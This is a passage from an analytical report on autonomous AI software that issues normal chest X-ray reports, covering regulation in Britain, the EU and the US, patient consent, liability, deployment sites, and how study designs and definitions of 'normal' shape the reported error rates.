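British policy has developed since Nash and colleagues published their analysis in April 2026, although mostly in other areas. In May the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, published draft regulations on how devices enter the British market. According to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026), they would replace the framework that Britain kept from the old EU directives. The draft regulations are separate from IR(ME)R.

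The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the government set up to advise on future rules, published its recommendations in September. It recommended that oversight of AI that makes its own decisions should "mirror" the way health professionals are assessed, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. It also recommended authorising such systems in stages, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates that learner drivers display. A staged scheme would suit software like ChestLink, which could begin with low-risk patients and move on to others as evidence accumulated.

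The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), but this does not amend the regulations. Until Parliament or ministers change IR(ME)R, or the Care Quality Commission changes its interpretation of it, the August guidance is the safest statement of what an English hospital may do. The Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* includes the view that humans should retain oversight and responsibility for clinical judgment.

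### The rest of Europe

Britain's IR(ME)R implements a 2013 EU radiation directive that makes a practitioner responsible for the clinical evaluation of each medical exposure. EU countries have their own laws implementing the directive. "Responsible" is more open to interpretation than "must read the image", so countries may apply the requirement differently.

Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has not moved to autonomous reporting. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* attributes this to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act, which it says require a physician to validate a diagnostic result before it goes to the patient or referring doctor. This seems to overstate the AI Act, which has no general rule that a doctor must approve each result. The Act treats AI in devices like ChestLink as high-risk and requires that people can oversee it effectively, which could mean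 monitoring the system and being able to stop it. Its high-risk requirements for medical devices have yet to take effect. Dutch law alone may well be enough to support the hospital's position.

Europe has also certified autonomous reporting beyond chest X-rays. In September 2026, the company Vara gained a CE certificate for software that reports normal screening mammograms without a radiologist, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

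### Automated decisions and the patient's consent

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Nash and colleagues consider a clinical diagnosis significant enough for this right to apply, and conclude that patients must be able to opt out of autonomous reporting.

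In the EU, an opt-out may not be enough. In a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 is a general prohibition with exceptions, which applies even if the person never objects. For health data, the main exceptions are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest. On that reading, a hospital not covered by such a law would need each patient's explicit consent first. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, relaxing the rule for most personal data but keeping tight limits on automated decisions that use health data.

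Under the SCHUFA judgment, a normal report may count as an automated decision even though the referring doctor decides what happens next. The court held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. A GP who receives a final report of "no abnormality", and has no radiologist's opinion to set against it, will often rely on it heavily. If the GP orders a CT scan anyway because the patient is losing weight, the vendor has a better argument that the report was not a decision. No court appears to have applied the judgment to radiology.

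Either rule would complicate the workflow, because the hospital would have to record each patient's choice before the software processes the X-ray and send the X-rays of those who refuse to a radiologist. Nash and colleagues also want hospitals to label reports as AI-generated and to let the referring doctor ask for a radiologist's review. Refusals could be common. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. People may answer differently when the alternative is a two-week wait, but a hospital should not assume that nearly everyone will agree.

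### Who is liable for a miss

Suppose the software reports an X-ray as normal when it shows lung cancer, the GP reassures the patient, and the cancer is found a year later. If a radiologist had reported the X-ray, the patient's claim would probably focus on the radiologist and the hospital that employs them. In this case no radiologist read it, and the manufacturer can point out that it never promised to find every cancer. The hospital can say that it used a certified product as instructed, and the GP can say that doctors are meant to rely on a final report.

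Nash and colleagues find no established framework for deciding who is responsible when AI reports X-rays autonomously. Under the instructions for commercial radiology AI, the health professional who uses it is typically responsible for all resulting decisions. That works when a radiologist reads the image, but in autonomous use it is unclear who the user is. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital. Nash and colleagues expect court cases to settle part of the question.

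Between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group told the National Commission that the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. Doctors worry about becoming a "liability sink", taking the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of preventing. The Commission recognised that risk. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, welcomed this but told Healthcare Management that its report lacked specific recommendations for updating the law.

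EU rules will soon be somewhat clearer under a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient can claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence, but must still show that the software was defective. A single missed cancer may not prove that if the maker advertised 99% sensitivity. A pattern of similar misses that the maker knew about would be much stronger evidence. This gives hospitals another reason to record the score, threshold and software version behind each autonomous normal report. Leiden is already working on audit logs, insurance cover and rules for cases in which the software and a doctor disagree.

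### The United States

As of December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any software to issue a final normal report on a chest X-ray without a radiologist. In 2022, Oxipit hoped to apply for FDA authorisation once ChestLink was running autonomously in Europe, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. In 2026, Sectra still described approvals outside Europe as future work.

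Several recent American announcements concern software that writes reports, and readers could easily mistake them for approvals of autonomous reporting. In June 2026, Aidoc received the FDA's breakthrough designation for a feature that drafts text on more than 100 chest X-ray findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Cognita had received the same designation for its own drafting tool by March (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and a faster review, but it does not permit sale. These tools also produce drafts "for a radiologist to review" (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

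Other products do have clearance, but only to help a human reader. DeepHealth's software, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, marks suspected abnormalities in four categories, including nodules and air around the lung (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Qure.ai's qXR-Detect highlights findings in six regions of the image for radiologists and other doctors (AuntMinnie, *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*). The FDA cleared both through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

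An autonomous chest X-ray product would have no obvious equivalent, so it would probably need the slower De Novo route for new kinds of device. That can take more than a year from application to decision, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. The FDA does not object to autonomy in principle. In 2018 it used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. A trial of autonomous normal chest X-ray reporting would have much more to demonstrate, because a normal report has to exclude dozens of diseases and IDx-DR looks for only one.

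A company also cannot avoid FDA regulation by calling its product decision support. The agency has loosened its guidance for some software that works from a radiologist's written findings, but software that analyses the image itself is still a regulated device, as a researcher explains in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

### Where ChestLink reports X-rays today

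Oxipit expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023. Little public information about it has appeared since, mostly in the company's own case studies.

| Site | What ChestLink does | What people still do | Chest X-rays at the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Šeškinės clinic, Vilnius | Reports about 80% of X-rays from occupational health checks | Radiologists sign all reports | Over 2,700 a month |
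| Kaunas city clinic | Reports normal X-rays from occupational health checks | Not stated | 110,000 a year |
| Leiden University Medical Centre | Identifies normal X-rays | A physician validates every result | About 23,000 a year |
| Vestre Viken, Norway | Drafts normal reports in a pilot | Radiologists review the drafts | Not stated |

The Vilnius clinic comes closest to using the software without a radiologist reading the images. In Oxipit's June 2025 case study, *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*, the head of radiology, Antanas Pempe, says that the examining doctor can act on a normal result from the software immediately, without waiting for a radiologist. The clinic's payment rules still require a radiologist to sign off every report, and the clinic says future legal changes could allow full automation. It is unclear from the case study whether the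 radiologist looks at the image before signing. If so, the radiologist could still catch an abnormality the software missed, but perhaps after the patient has left with a certificate.

The clinic doesn't say how many X-rays are reported automatically. If all 2,700 monthly X-rays came from occupational checks, 80% would be 2,160 a month, or about 26,000 a year. The true number must be lower, because the clinic also X-rays patients for family doctors and paediatricians. Oxipit calculated that ChestLink could report 26% of the Kaunas city clinic's chest X-rays, or 28,600 a year. That is also an upper limit, because that clinic introduced ChestLink only at its occupational medicine centre. Oxipit announced the Kaunas installation in September 2022, before it expected any site to be fully autonomous, so the software may have been producing preliminary reports. Even if both upper limits were the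 actual volumes, they would total about 55,000 X-rays a year, compared with 8.4 million chest X-rays in England.

Elsewhere, people still read the X-rays or the software is used for something else. When Oxipit (2025) announced the Norwegian pilot, the health trust described use without radiologist review as a "future goal". In validation tests in Leiden, ChestLink could have reported 15–20% of about 20,000 X-rays. The hospital is exploring whether radiographers or physician assistants could do a first check of the X-rays the software selects. That might satisfy the law and save radiologists' time, though the hospital would still have to pay someone to do the check. Oxipit has also announced that the laboratory and imaging group Unilabs chose its products for triage and second reading, starting in Portugal, and that the German Medical Institute in Cyprus chose "semi-autonomous" reports that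 the software fills in beforehand.

Both Lithuanian clinics use ChestLink on people who need a certificate for a job or a driving licence. Most of them are healthy, so this is a sensible group to start with because there is little disease to miss. But it is hard to learn from them how often the software misses disease in hospital patients. Someone who felt well at the time of the X-ray may also have no reason to come back until a missed tumour causes symptoms.

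## Deciding what is normal and when a finding was missed

Counting confident misses requires first deciding which findings make an X-ray abnormal and how to establish that a finding is there. Both choices can greatly change the error rate even when the software stays the same. In the Finnish study of ChestLink, the number of misses was 156 by one standard and nine by another.

### Definitions of normal

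Radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Nash and colleagues point out that what counts as normal may depend on the patient. An X-ray that is normal for an elderly person with chronic lung disease may not be for a healthy young adult, and a patient who has just had chest surgery will have changes that would be alarming in anyone else.

The strictest definition of a normal X-ray allows no finding at all. In the first Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues counted even long-standing changes and harmless anatomical variations as abnormal, according to HealthITAnalytics. The software's ten misses therefore included an extra rib.

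A looser definition counts an X-ray as normal if it shows nothing that a radiologist ought to mention. In the second Danish study, Plesner and colleagues had two radiologists sort X-rays into remarkable and unremarkable, using a list of unremarkable findings drawn up in advance. Missing an extra rib need no longer count as an error, but missing a finding that belongs in the report still counts, even if nobody would treat it.

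"No actionable finding", the wording in ChestLink's European registration, is looser again. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) used a similar rule in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, calling an X-ray normal if the patient needed no further imaging or follow-up. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, which covered 14,057 outpatients, looked for X-rays with "no actionable disease". The software wrongly put about 42 X-rays in that group, or 0.3% of the total. About eight of these, or 0.06% of the total, had significant findings, none of them critical. This definition is difficult to apply because a doctor's decision to act doesn't depend on the image alone. A GP might act on a slightly enlarged heart in a breathless patient and ignore it in someone who feels well.

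Smith and colleagues set out the detailed checklist that Behold.ai uses to define a normal X-ray for red dot. The patient must have breathed in, the spine must be visible behind the heart, and the image must include the tips of the lungs and the angles at the bottom where fluid collects. The lungs, the space around them, the centre of the chest, the bones and the upper abdomen must all be free of abnormality, except that patients over 35 may have a mildly curved spine. The only medical devices allowed are heart-monitor leads and clips. An X-ray too poor to judge counts as abnormal.

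Counting poor images as errors is sensible because nobody can truthfully report the tips of the lungs as normal if the image does not show them, even if the patient is healthy. Most studies exclude poor images, so their error rates do not show whether the software would have rejected them.

The table compares how red dot's checklist and two studies treat the same four X-rays. The Dutch study is *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024).

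| If the software auto-reports an X-ray with | Red dot checklist | Dutch study | Oulu study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A healed rib fracture | Error | Error, clinically relevant | No error |
| A pacemaker in the right place | Error | Error, clinically irrelevant | Not stated |
| A little fluid around one lung | Error, possibly serious | Error, urgent | Error |
| The tips of the lungs cut off | Error | Left out of the study | Left out of the study |

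Schalekamp and colleagues also give enough detail to show how the definition of abnormal affects the results. They ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, which scores ten kinds of abnormality, on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Three chest radiologists had graded each X-ray as normal, clinically irrelevant, clinically relevant, urgent or critical. At the more cautious of two thresholds, the software auto-reported 314 X-rays. The next table shows the results for those 314, recalculated under three definitions of abnormal. Each definition counts X-rays graded below its cut-off as normal.

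| An X-ray is abnormal if it has | Misses | Autonomous normal reports that are wrong | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any finding | 60 | 19.1% | 95.0% | 53.0% |
| A clinically relevant finding or worse | 15 | 4.8% | 98.3% | 36.9% |
| An urgent or critical finding | 4 | 1.3% | 99.2% | 27.0% |

With the same software, images and threshold, the chance that an autonomous normal report is wrong varies from about one in five to one in 80, depending on the definition of normal. Specificity falls as the definition loosens because many more X-rays count as normal, and the software doesn't report most of the extra ones as normal. Schalekamp and colleagues give a specificity of 53% next to the 99.2% sensitivity for urgent and critical findings, but they leave out the X-rays with milder findings. This exclusion makes the software look better than it could under any single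 definition applied to all the patients.

In the Dutch paper's abstract and in *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, "sensitivity" means the share of normal X-rays that the software recognises, which is usually called specificity. This reversal has already caused confusion in the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, which lists the Dutch software's sensitivity as 92%. That figure matches the share of normal X-rays the software recognised at its default threshold. Its sensitivity in the usual sense, the share of abnormal X-rays it detected, was only 74% at that threshold.

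### How studies establish what an X-ray shows

A study also needs a reference standard, the procedure that decides what each X-ray shows. The easiest is to use the report that a radiologist wrote at the time. Hospitals have thousands of these reports, and language software can turn them into labels. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a study of ChestEye at a hospital in São Paulo, used large language models and text-matching rules to extract findings from chest specialists' reports.

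Language software also makes mistakes, which accounted for 46 of the 202 cases in Oulu where ChestLink seemed to have missed something. Some reports are also too vague to label. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) checked 529 reports that seemed to disagree with Oxipit's image software and found nonspecific wording, such as "known extensive disease", in 94.

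A more serious problem is that the radiologist may have been wrong. If the radiologist and the software both overlook a tumour, the study records a correct normal report. If only the software notices it, the study records a false alarm. Judging the software against the radiologist therefore hides the misses they share, and software trained on radiologists' reports could easily share many.

Estimates of how often radiologists miss findings differ by a factor of about 100. In *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*, by Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues (2022), two chest specialists reread 2,407 X-rays that radiologists in India and the United States had reported as normal. They looked for nine kinds of finding and found at least one in 342 X-rays (14.2%). Topff and colleagues reported missed findings in 0.1% of 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals.

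The two studies searched for missed findings very differently. Kaviani and colleagues' specialists looked at every image and counted trivial findings such as old scars. They had no CT scans for confirmation, and readers who are looking for missed findings may see too many. Topff and colleagues counted only clinically relevant findings, and people looked only at X-rays where Oxipit's software disagreed with the report. A radiologist employed by Oxipit dismissed over 99% of these, at an average of about three seconds each. As estimates of missed findings that matter, Kaviani and colleagues' 14.2% is probably too high and Topff and colleagues' 0.1% is probably too low. Only the first study could detect findings that both the original radiologist and the software had missed, and its examples include nodules and a collapsed lung.

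A panel that reads every image without knowing the software's result avoids much of this bias. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) used the majority vote of three radiologists. Voting overrides one radiologist's mistakes, but if only one radiologist correctly spots a faint nodule, the X-ray still counts as normal, and software that auto-reports it as normal is scored as correct.

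Panels also differ in what other information they see. Schalekamp and colleagues' three readers could look at the original report, which told them why the doctor had ordered the X-ray, but not at CT scans or earlier X-rays. Kumar and colleagues' readers, a breast radiologist and a general radiologist with one year of experience, also saw the original reports. Their verdicts matched those reports almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94 (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reports may have been excellent, or the readers may have tended to go along with a colleague's opinion already on the screen, in which case the panel added little to the original report.

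CT can settle many of these doubts, and the panel in the first Danish study could use it when a scan was available. But CT also shows disease that no one could see on the X-ray. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a team at each hospital therefore first used the CT scan to decide whether the patient had any of seven abnormalities, and then judged whether each one was reasonably identifiable on the X-ray. Hindsight can bias the second judgement, since a shadow is much easier to find when the CT scan has shown where to look. Patients who have had CT are also an unusual group, because doctors tend to order a scan when they already suspect something.

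A tumour that is invisible on the X-ray should not count as a miss when a study compares software with radiologists, because neither could have found it. It should count when the study is meant to tell GPs how far a normal report rules out cancer, whoever wrote the report.

A company or hospital can also have radiologists check only the X-rays that the software auto-reported as normal, as in the red dot audit. This is efficient, since every abnormal X-ray that the software wrongly cleared must be among them, and it directly measures how often an autonomous normal report is wrong. It cannot give sensitivity, because nobody has counted the abnormal X-rays that the software did not auto-report. The radiologists also know that the software reported these X-rays as normal, which may make them less alert.

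Later scans and diagnoses are the best evidence of whether an X-ray was truly normal, but studies tend to look them up only for cases already in doubt. Kumar and colleagues' software was counted as missing two findings. One was a subtle shadow in the left upper chest that turned out to be cancer. The other was a fullness near the root of the right lung, but a later CT scan was normal, so by that standard the software had been right. The paper does not describe a similar search for the 346 patients whose X-rays both the software and the panel had called normal. Checking only the counted misses could lower the total, as it did here, but could not find abnormalities that both the software and the panel had missed.

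*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* rated the certainty of the evidence from 11 studies as low, partly because their reference standards varied. It raised concerns that three of the studies had not judged all their X-rays by the same standard.

### The Oulu study of ChestLink

The Oulu study shows how much a reference standard can change a result. Keski-Filppula and colleagues collected 10,000 chest X-rays of primary-care patients from 2019 and 2020. They excluded children, pregnant women, technically poor images and all views except standing back-to-front, then ran ChestLink on the remaining 9,579. One of the five authors, Naglis Ramanauskas, worked for Oxipit, which also supplied the language software used to analyse the original reports. A translation service translated the reports from Finnish, and the software then searched them for 75 findings.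 Keski-Filppula and colleagues declared no funding.

ChestLink auto-reported 1,701 X-rays. The language software had found an abnormality in the radiologist's report for 202 of them. The researchers removed 46 language errors, which left 156 X-rays that a radiologist had called abnormal and ChestLink had called normal. Two experienced radiologists from Oulu, who co-wrote the paper, then reviewed the 156 images together. They decided that in 147 of them the reported finding was insignificant, overdiagnosed or otherwise unremarkable. These findings included healed rib fractures, slight thickening of the lining of the lung and small linear areas of collapse.

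The other nine were confirmed misses. Four patients had a slightly enlarged heart, four had slightly increased lung density and one had a small amount of fluid around a lung. The paper describes the effect on patient safety as negligible, though it accepts that the four cases of increased lung density might be mild pneumonia. None of the misses was a mass, a collapsed lung or pneumonia filling a lobe. That left 1,692 correct normal reports, or 17.7% of all the X-rays.

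Keski-Filppula and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. Their counts are detailed enough to recalculate both figures from the original reports. The middle row of the table is hypothetical and shows the results if the researchers had tossed a coin for each of the 156 X-rays instead of rereading it.

| How the 156 disagreements were settled | Misses | Sensitivity | Specificity | Autonomous normal reports that are wrong |
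| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original report is always right | 156 | 96.9% | 34.4% | 9.2% |
| Coin toss | 78 | 98.4% | 35.5% | 4.6% |
| Two radiologists reread the images | 9 | 99.8% | 36.4% | 0.5% |

Every X-ray given a second opinion had already been counted as a miss, so the second opinion could only confirm the miss or cancel it. Tossing a coin for each X-ray would have cancelled about half the misses. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) makes the same point about a coin. It calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against using it to calculate sensitivity.

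The guidance also gives a hypothetical example in which each person's true disease status is known. A new test and an older one examine 220 people, 51 of whom have the disease. The new test finds 44 of the 51, so its sensitivity is 86.3%. If researchers then apply a perfect test only to the nine people on whom the two tests disagree, the new test appears to have found 45 of 46 diseased people, a sensitivity of 97.8%. Six diseased people are left out of this count because both tests missed them, and one healthy person is wrongly included because both tests diagnosed the disease. Even a perfect test can therefore produce a wrong estimate of sensitivity if researchers use it only to settle disagreements.

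Here is which X-rays the two Oulu radiologists looked at again.

| | Original report normal | Original report abnormal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-reported by ChestLink | 1,545 (8 reread) | 156 (all reread) |
| Kept for a radiologist | 2,952 (none reread) | 4,926 (none reread) |

The eight came from an extra check, in which the researchers read the original reports of 1,499 X-rays that both ChestLink and the language software had called normal. In eight, the radiologist had described a finding, such as a suspected rib fracture or possible pneumonia. These were the only reread X-rays that could have added to the misses and so lowered the figure, but the two radiologists judged all eight to be normal or insignificant. They reread 164 of the 9,579 X-rays in total, less than 2%, and agreed with the software in 155.

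They may well have been right each time. Radiologists mention many things that don't matter, and a report is weak evidence that the software was wrong if two experienced colleagues can't see the problem. But these two knew what the original report described, and the paper does not say whether they also knew ChestLink's verdict. Mixing in some X-rays that ChestLink had not called normal would have made its verdict harder to guess.

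Rereading every X-ray could have changed the result, mainly because no one looked again at the 1,537 that ChestLink and the original radiologist both called normal. If 1% of these had a significant finding, that would add 15 misses to the nine, and 1.4% of the autonomous normal reports would be wrong instead of 0.5%. If 5% did, there would be 86 misses in all, sensitivity would be about 98.3%, and one autonomous normal report in 20 would be wrong. The study has no data to show which rate is closer to the truth. The true rate should be lower than among all X-rays reported as normal, because the software also gave these very low abnormality scores.

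The two radiologists dismissed 94% of the findings they reviewed among the 156, but nobody applied their standard to the 4,926 X-rays that were reported as abnormal and kept by ChestLink. This may make the comparison unfair, because ChestLink was counted as right whether it auto-reported or kept an X-ray with a healed rib fracture. The X-ray was reclassified as normal in the first case and stayed abnormal in the second.

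Treating both groups alike would mostly affect specificity. If half of the 4,926 had only insignificant findings, sensitivity would fall only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.6%, but specificity would drop from 36.4% to about 24%, because 2,463 more of the X-rays that the software kept would count as normal. Nobody corrected language errors among the X-rays that the software kept, either.

Full rereading could also have improved ChestLink's measured results. ChestLink flagged 2,952 X-rays that the original radiologist had called normal, and some of them probably showed disease that the radiologist had missed. Any that did were wrongly counted as false alarms.

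Schalekamp and colleagues rightly say that the Oulu design biased the measured performance. The Oulu paper lists the reference standard as the study's main limitation and notes that there were no CT scans or follow-up. The study is still good evidence that, when ChestLink disagreed with a radiologist about a primary-care X-ray, the finding was usually minor, but it is weak evidence for a sensitivity of 99.8%. To measure sensitivity, the researchers would have needed to reread at least a random sample from each of the other three groups, as the FDA recommends when checking everyone is impractical.

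### Grading severity, and how far radiologists agree

Most studies grade misses by seriousness, and the grade often determines whether the software looks safe. The first Danish study used three grades: critical findings, which might affect the patient immediately; findings that should always be reported but would rarely affect the patient directly; and findings that need no mention. Kaviani and colleagues used a scale from 1, not clinically important, to 5, critically important. Their paper gives the number of missed findings of at least borderline importance as 273 out of 410 in one place and 312 out of 410 in another.

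Schalekamp and colleagues used a fixed list to grade each type of finding. Consolidation was urgent, for example, and an enlarged heart was clinically relevant. A fixed list keeps grading consistent and makes it hard to change grades after seeing the results, but it doesn't account for the individual patient. For example, one of the software's four urgent misses was a small nodule that earlier and later CT scans showed to be a harmless lymph node. The Oulu radiologists judged each case individually, which allows for common sense but leaves more room for leniency.

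The lists differ on which findings are significant. Smith and colleagues' list of possibly significant findings includes nodules, masses, fluid around the lung and fluid within it, but leaves out consolidation, so a missed pneumonia would not count as significant. It would be urgent on the Dutch list. Both lists include fluid around a lung, yet Keski-Filppula and colleagues write that a small amount has little clinical relevance.

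The graders are nearly always radiologists, and there are often very few of them. In the second Danish study, one chest radiologist graded the misses. In the study by Topff and colleagues, a radiologist employed by Oxipit judged 47 overlooked findings clinically relevant, but the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed only 35. They rejected seven because the finding was not clearly there, three because it was old and unchanged, and two because it didn't matter. So they disagreed more often about whether a finding existed than about how serious it was. Oxipit's radiologist had no access to earlier images and so could not have known that three of the findings were old.

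Votes on severity can be close. In the study by Schalekamp and colleagues, all three readers agreed that one of the software's four urgent misses was urgent, a mass at the root of the left lung that CT confirmed. Only two of the three readers rated each of the other misses urgent. If one of those two had voted differently each time, the software might have had one urgent miss instead of four.

When the three readers all chose different grades, the researchers took the average. Suppose one reader thinks an X-ray is normal (grade 1), another sees something clinically relevant (grade 3) and the third sees a collapsed lung (grade 5). The average is 3. If the third reader is right and the software automatically reports the X-ray as normal, the study counts a critical miss as a clinically relevant one.

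How often radiologists disagree depends on the mix of X-rays. Topff and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 1–3% when normal and abnormal cases are mixed as in daily practice, while Kaviani and colleagues cite a study with a misinterpretation rate as high as 30%. The first figure is low because most everyday X-rays are easy. Keski-Filppula and colleagues acknowledge that slight changes in lung density are among the hardest findings to agree on, and these made up four of the nine Oulu misses.

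Even the low figure is large compared with the error rates that these studies try to measure. Nine misses among 9,579 X-rays is 0.09%. If two careful radiologists read all 9,579 and disagreed about only 1%, they would disagree about 96. The number of misses therefore depends heavily on which radiologists the researchers asked. The published confidence interval for sensitivity, 99.65% to 99.92%, accounts only for the chance of having drawn a different set of patients.

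### Whether minor findings should count

There are good reasons to discount insignificant findings. A normal report that leaves out a healed rib fracture usually does no harm, and many radiologists would leave it out too. Mentioning everything can worry patients and lead to unnecessary scans. Counting trivial misses also makes the serious ones harder to see. Of the Dutch software's 60 misses, 45 were clinically irrelevant. A hospital needs to know about the mass at the root of the lung far more than about wires left from an old heart operation. Keski-Filppula and colleagues argue that a chest X-ray in primary care is meant to rule out treatable disease, and that wear in the spine is common in older people who have no symptoms.

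The main argument against discounting minor findings is that their significance depends on facts missing from the image. The Oulu radiologists discounted pleural plaques, for example, which are patches of thickening on the lining of the lung. These are usually harmless but can be a sign of past asbestos exposure, which a GP may want to know about in a patient with a cough. A minor finding can also be useful later. If this year's report leaves out a small scar and no one checks the old image, the scar may seem new next year and lead to a CT scan.

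Discounting errors after the results are known also risks correcting the definition of an error in only one direction. Smith and colleagues first counted 36 errors among 930 auto-reported X-rays. Staff at the hospitals then said that many of these were of no clinical relevance, and the number fell to 22 under a definition closer to everyday practice. The hospitals' view was reasonable, and the paper gives both figures. But a company that revises its definition after seeing the errors will notice the ones it considers unfair, and has little reason to look for findings that the definition wrongly fails to count as errors.

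It is better to set the list of discounted findings before the software runs and apply it to every X-ray, including those the software keeps. Nash and colleagues want professional consensus or regulators to set the boundary, and manufacturers to disclose the definition they used in development and testing. Until then, a hospital should ask the vendor for every finding on the auto-reported X-rays, including those the study discounted, so its radiologists and GPs can decide which matter for its patients.

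## Estimating how many X-rays could be reported without a radiologist

In most hospital studies, the software auto-reports between 8% and 30% of chest X-rays. The best estimate for the NHS is about 20%. The share is usually higher in general practice and screening because more patients are healthy. The percentage of working time saved is smaller than the percentage of X-rays auto-reported.

### The formula, worked for three settings

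The share follows from the formula given earlier, where *p* is the proportion of X-rays that are abnormal:

auto-reported share = (1 − *p*) × specificity + *p* × (1 − sensitivity)

The second term, the missed abnormal X-rays, is small for any software safe enough to use, so the share is roughly the proportion of normal X-rays multiplied by the specificity. The table applies the formula to 10,000 X-rays in each of three settings, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 40%. The numbers are invented, but the rate of disease in the hospital column is about what the Danish and Dutch hospital studies found.

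| | Hospital | General practice | Screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal X-rays | 7,000 | 4,500 | 700 |
| Normal X-rays | 3,000 | 5,500 | 9,300 |
| Normal and auto-reported | 1,200 | 2,200 | 3,720 |
| Abnormal and auto-reported | 70 | 45 | 7 |
| Auto-reported share | 12.7% | 22.5% | 37.3% |
| Autonomous normal reports that are wrong | 5.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

In the screening programme, the same software reports three times as many X-rays as in the hospital, and its normal reports are much less likely to be wrong. Even perfect software could report only 30% of X-rays in the hospital, because the other 70% are abnormal.

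The name of the setting is only a rough guide to *p*. In *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) matched radiologists' reports from a provincial hospital in Vietnam against standard phrases for normal findings and found that 72% were normal.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays* (Blake, Das and colleagues, 2023) provides a real example from one NHS trust, East Kent. The study ran qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, on 993 X-rays, about a quarter from each of four sources. At least six of the nine authors worked for Qure.ai. The shares in the last column come from the paper's counts.

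| Source of the X-rays | Abnormal | Normal X-rays auto-reported | All X-rays auto-reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General practice | 43% | 68% | 39% |
| Outpatients | 60% | 73% | 30% |
| Accident and emergency | 63% | 65% | 24% |
| Inpatients | 78% | 60% | 14% |

The overall share was 26.7%, but that figure is for a department that gets equal numbers of X-rays from the four sources. One with mostly inpatients should expect about half that share. In the first Danish study, the shares were lower but the pattern was similar, with ChestLink correctly auto-reporting 7.8% of all the X-rays and 11.6% of those from outpatients (RSNA, 2023).

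### Why specificity changes from place to place

The accuracy of the formula's estimate depends on the specificity put into it, which varies with the patients. Keski-Filppula and colleagues mention that ChestLink had been tested on about a million X-rays, and that the share of normal ones it reported ranged from 10% to 55% depending on the collection. In the hospital column above, that range would give an auto-reported share of anywhere from under 4% to 17%.

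The share of X-rays that software could report alone can depend partly on patients' ages. *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays* (Dyer, Smith and colleagues, 2022) tested red dot on 4,060 X-rays from nine NHS hospital sites. All ten authors worked for Behold.ai. Of the X-rays that radiologists had called normal, red dot auto-reported about 63% for patients aged 18 to 30, 39% for those in their fifties, 25% for those in their sixties and 11% for those in their seventies. For patients in their eighties, it auto-reported one of 75 normal X-rays.

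The paper attributes the low share in older patients to real disease, since the radiologists knew each patient's age and could allow for it. That explains why fewer of the older patients had normal X-rays, but not why red dot recognised a smaller share of the normal ones. The radiologists probably accepted changes that were ordinary for an 80-year-old, while red dot, which analyses only the image, scored them as abnormal. qXR did not have this problem in East Kent, where it auto-reported 66% of the normal X-rays in patients aged 18 to 52 and 67% in those aged 72 and over. A hospital with many elderly patients could therefore get very different shares from two products that perform equally well on average.

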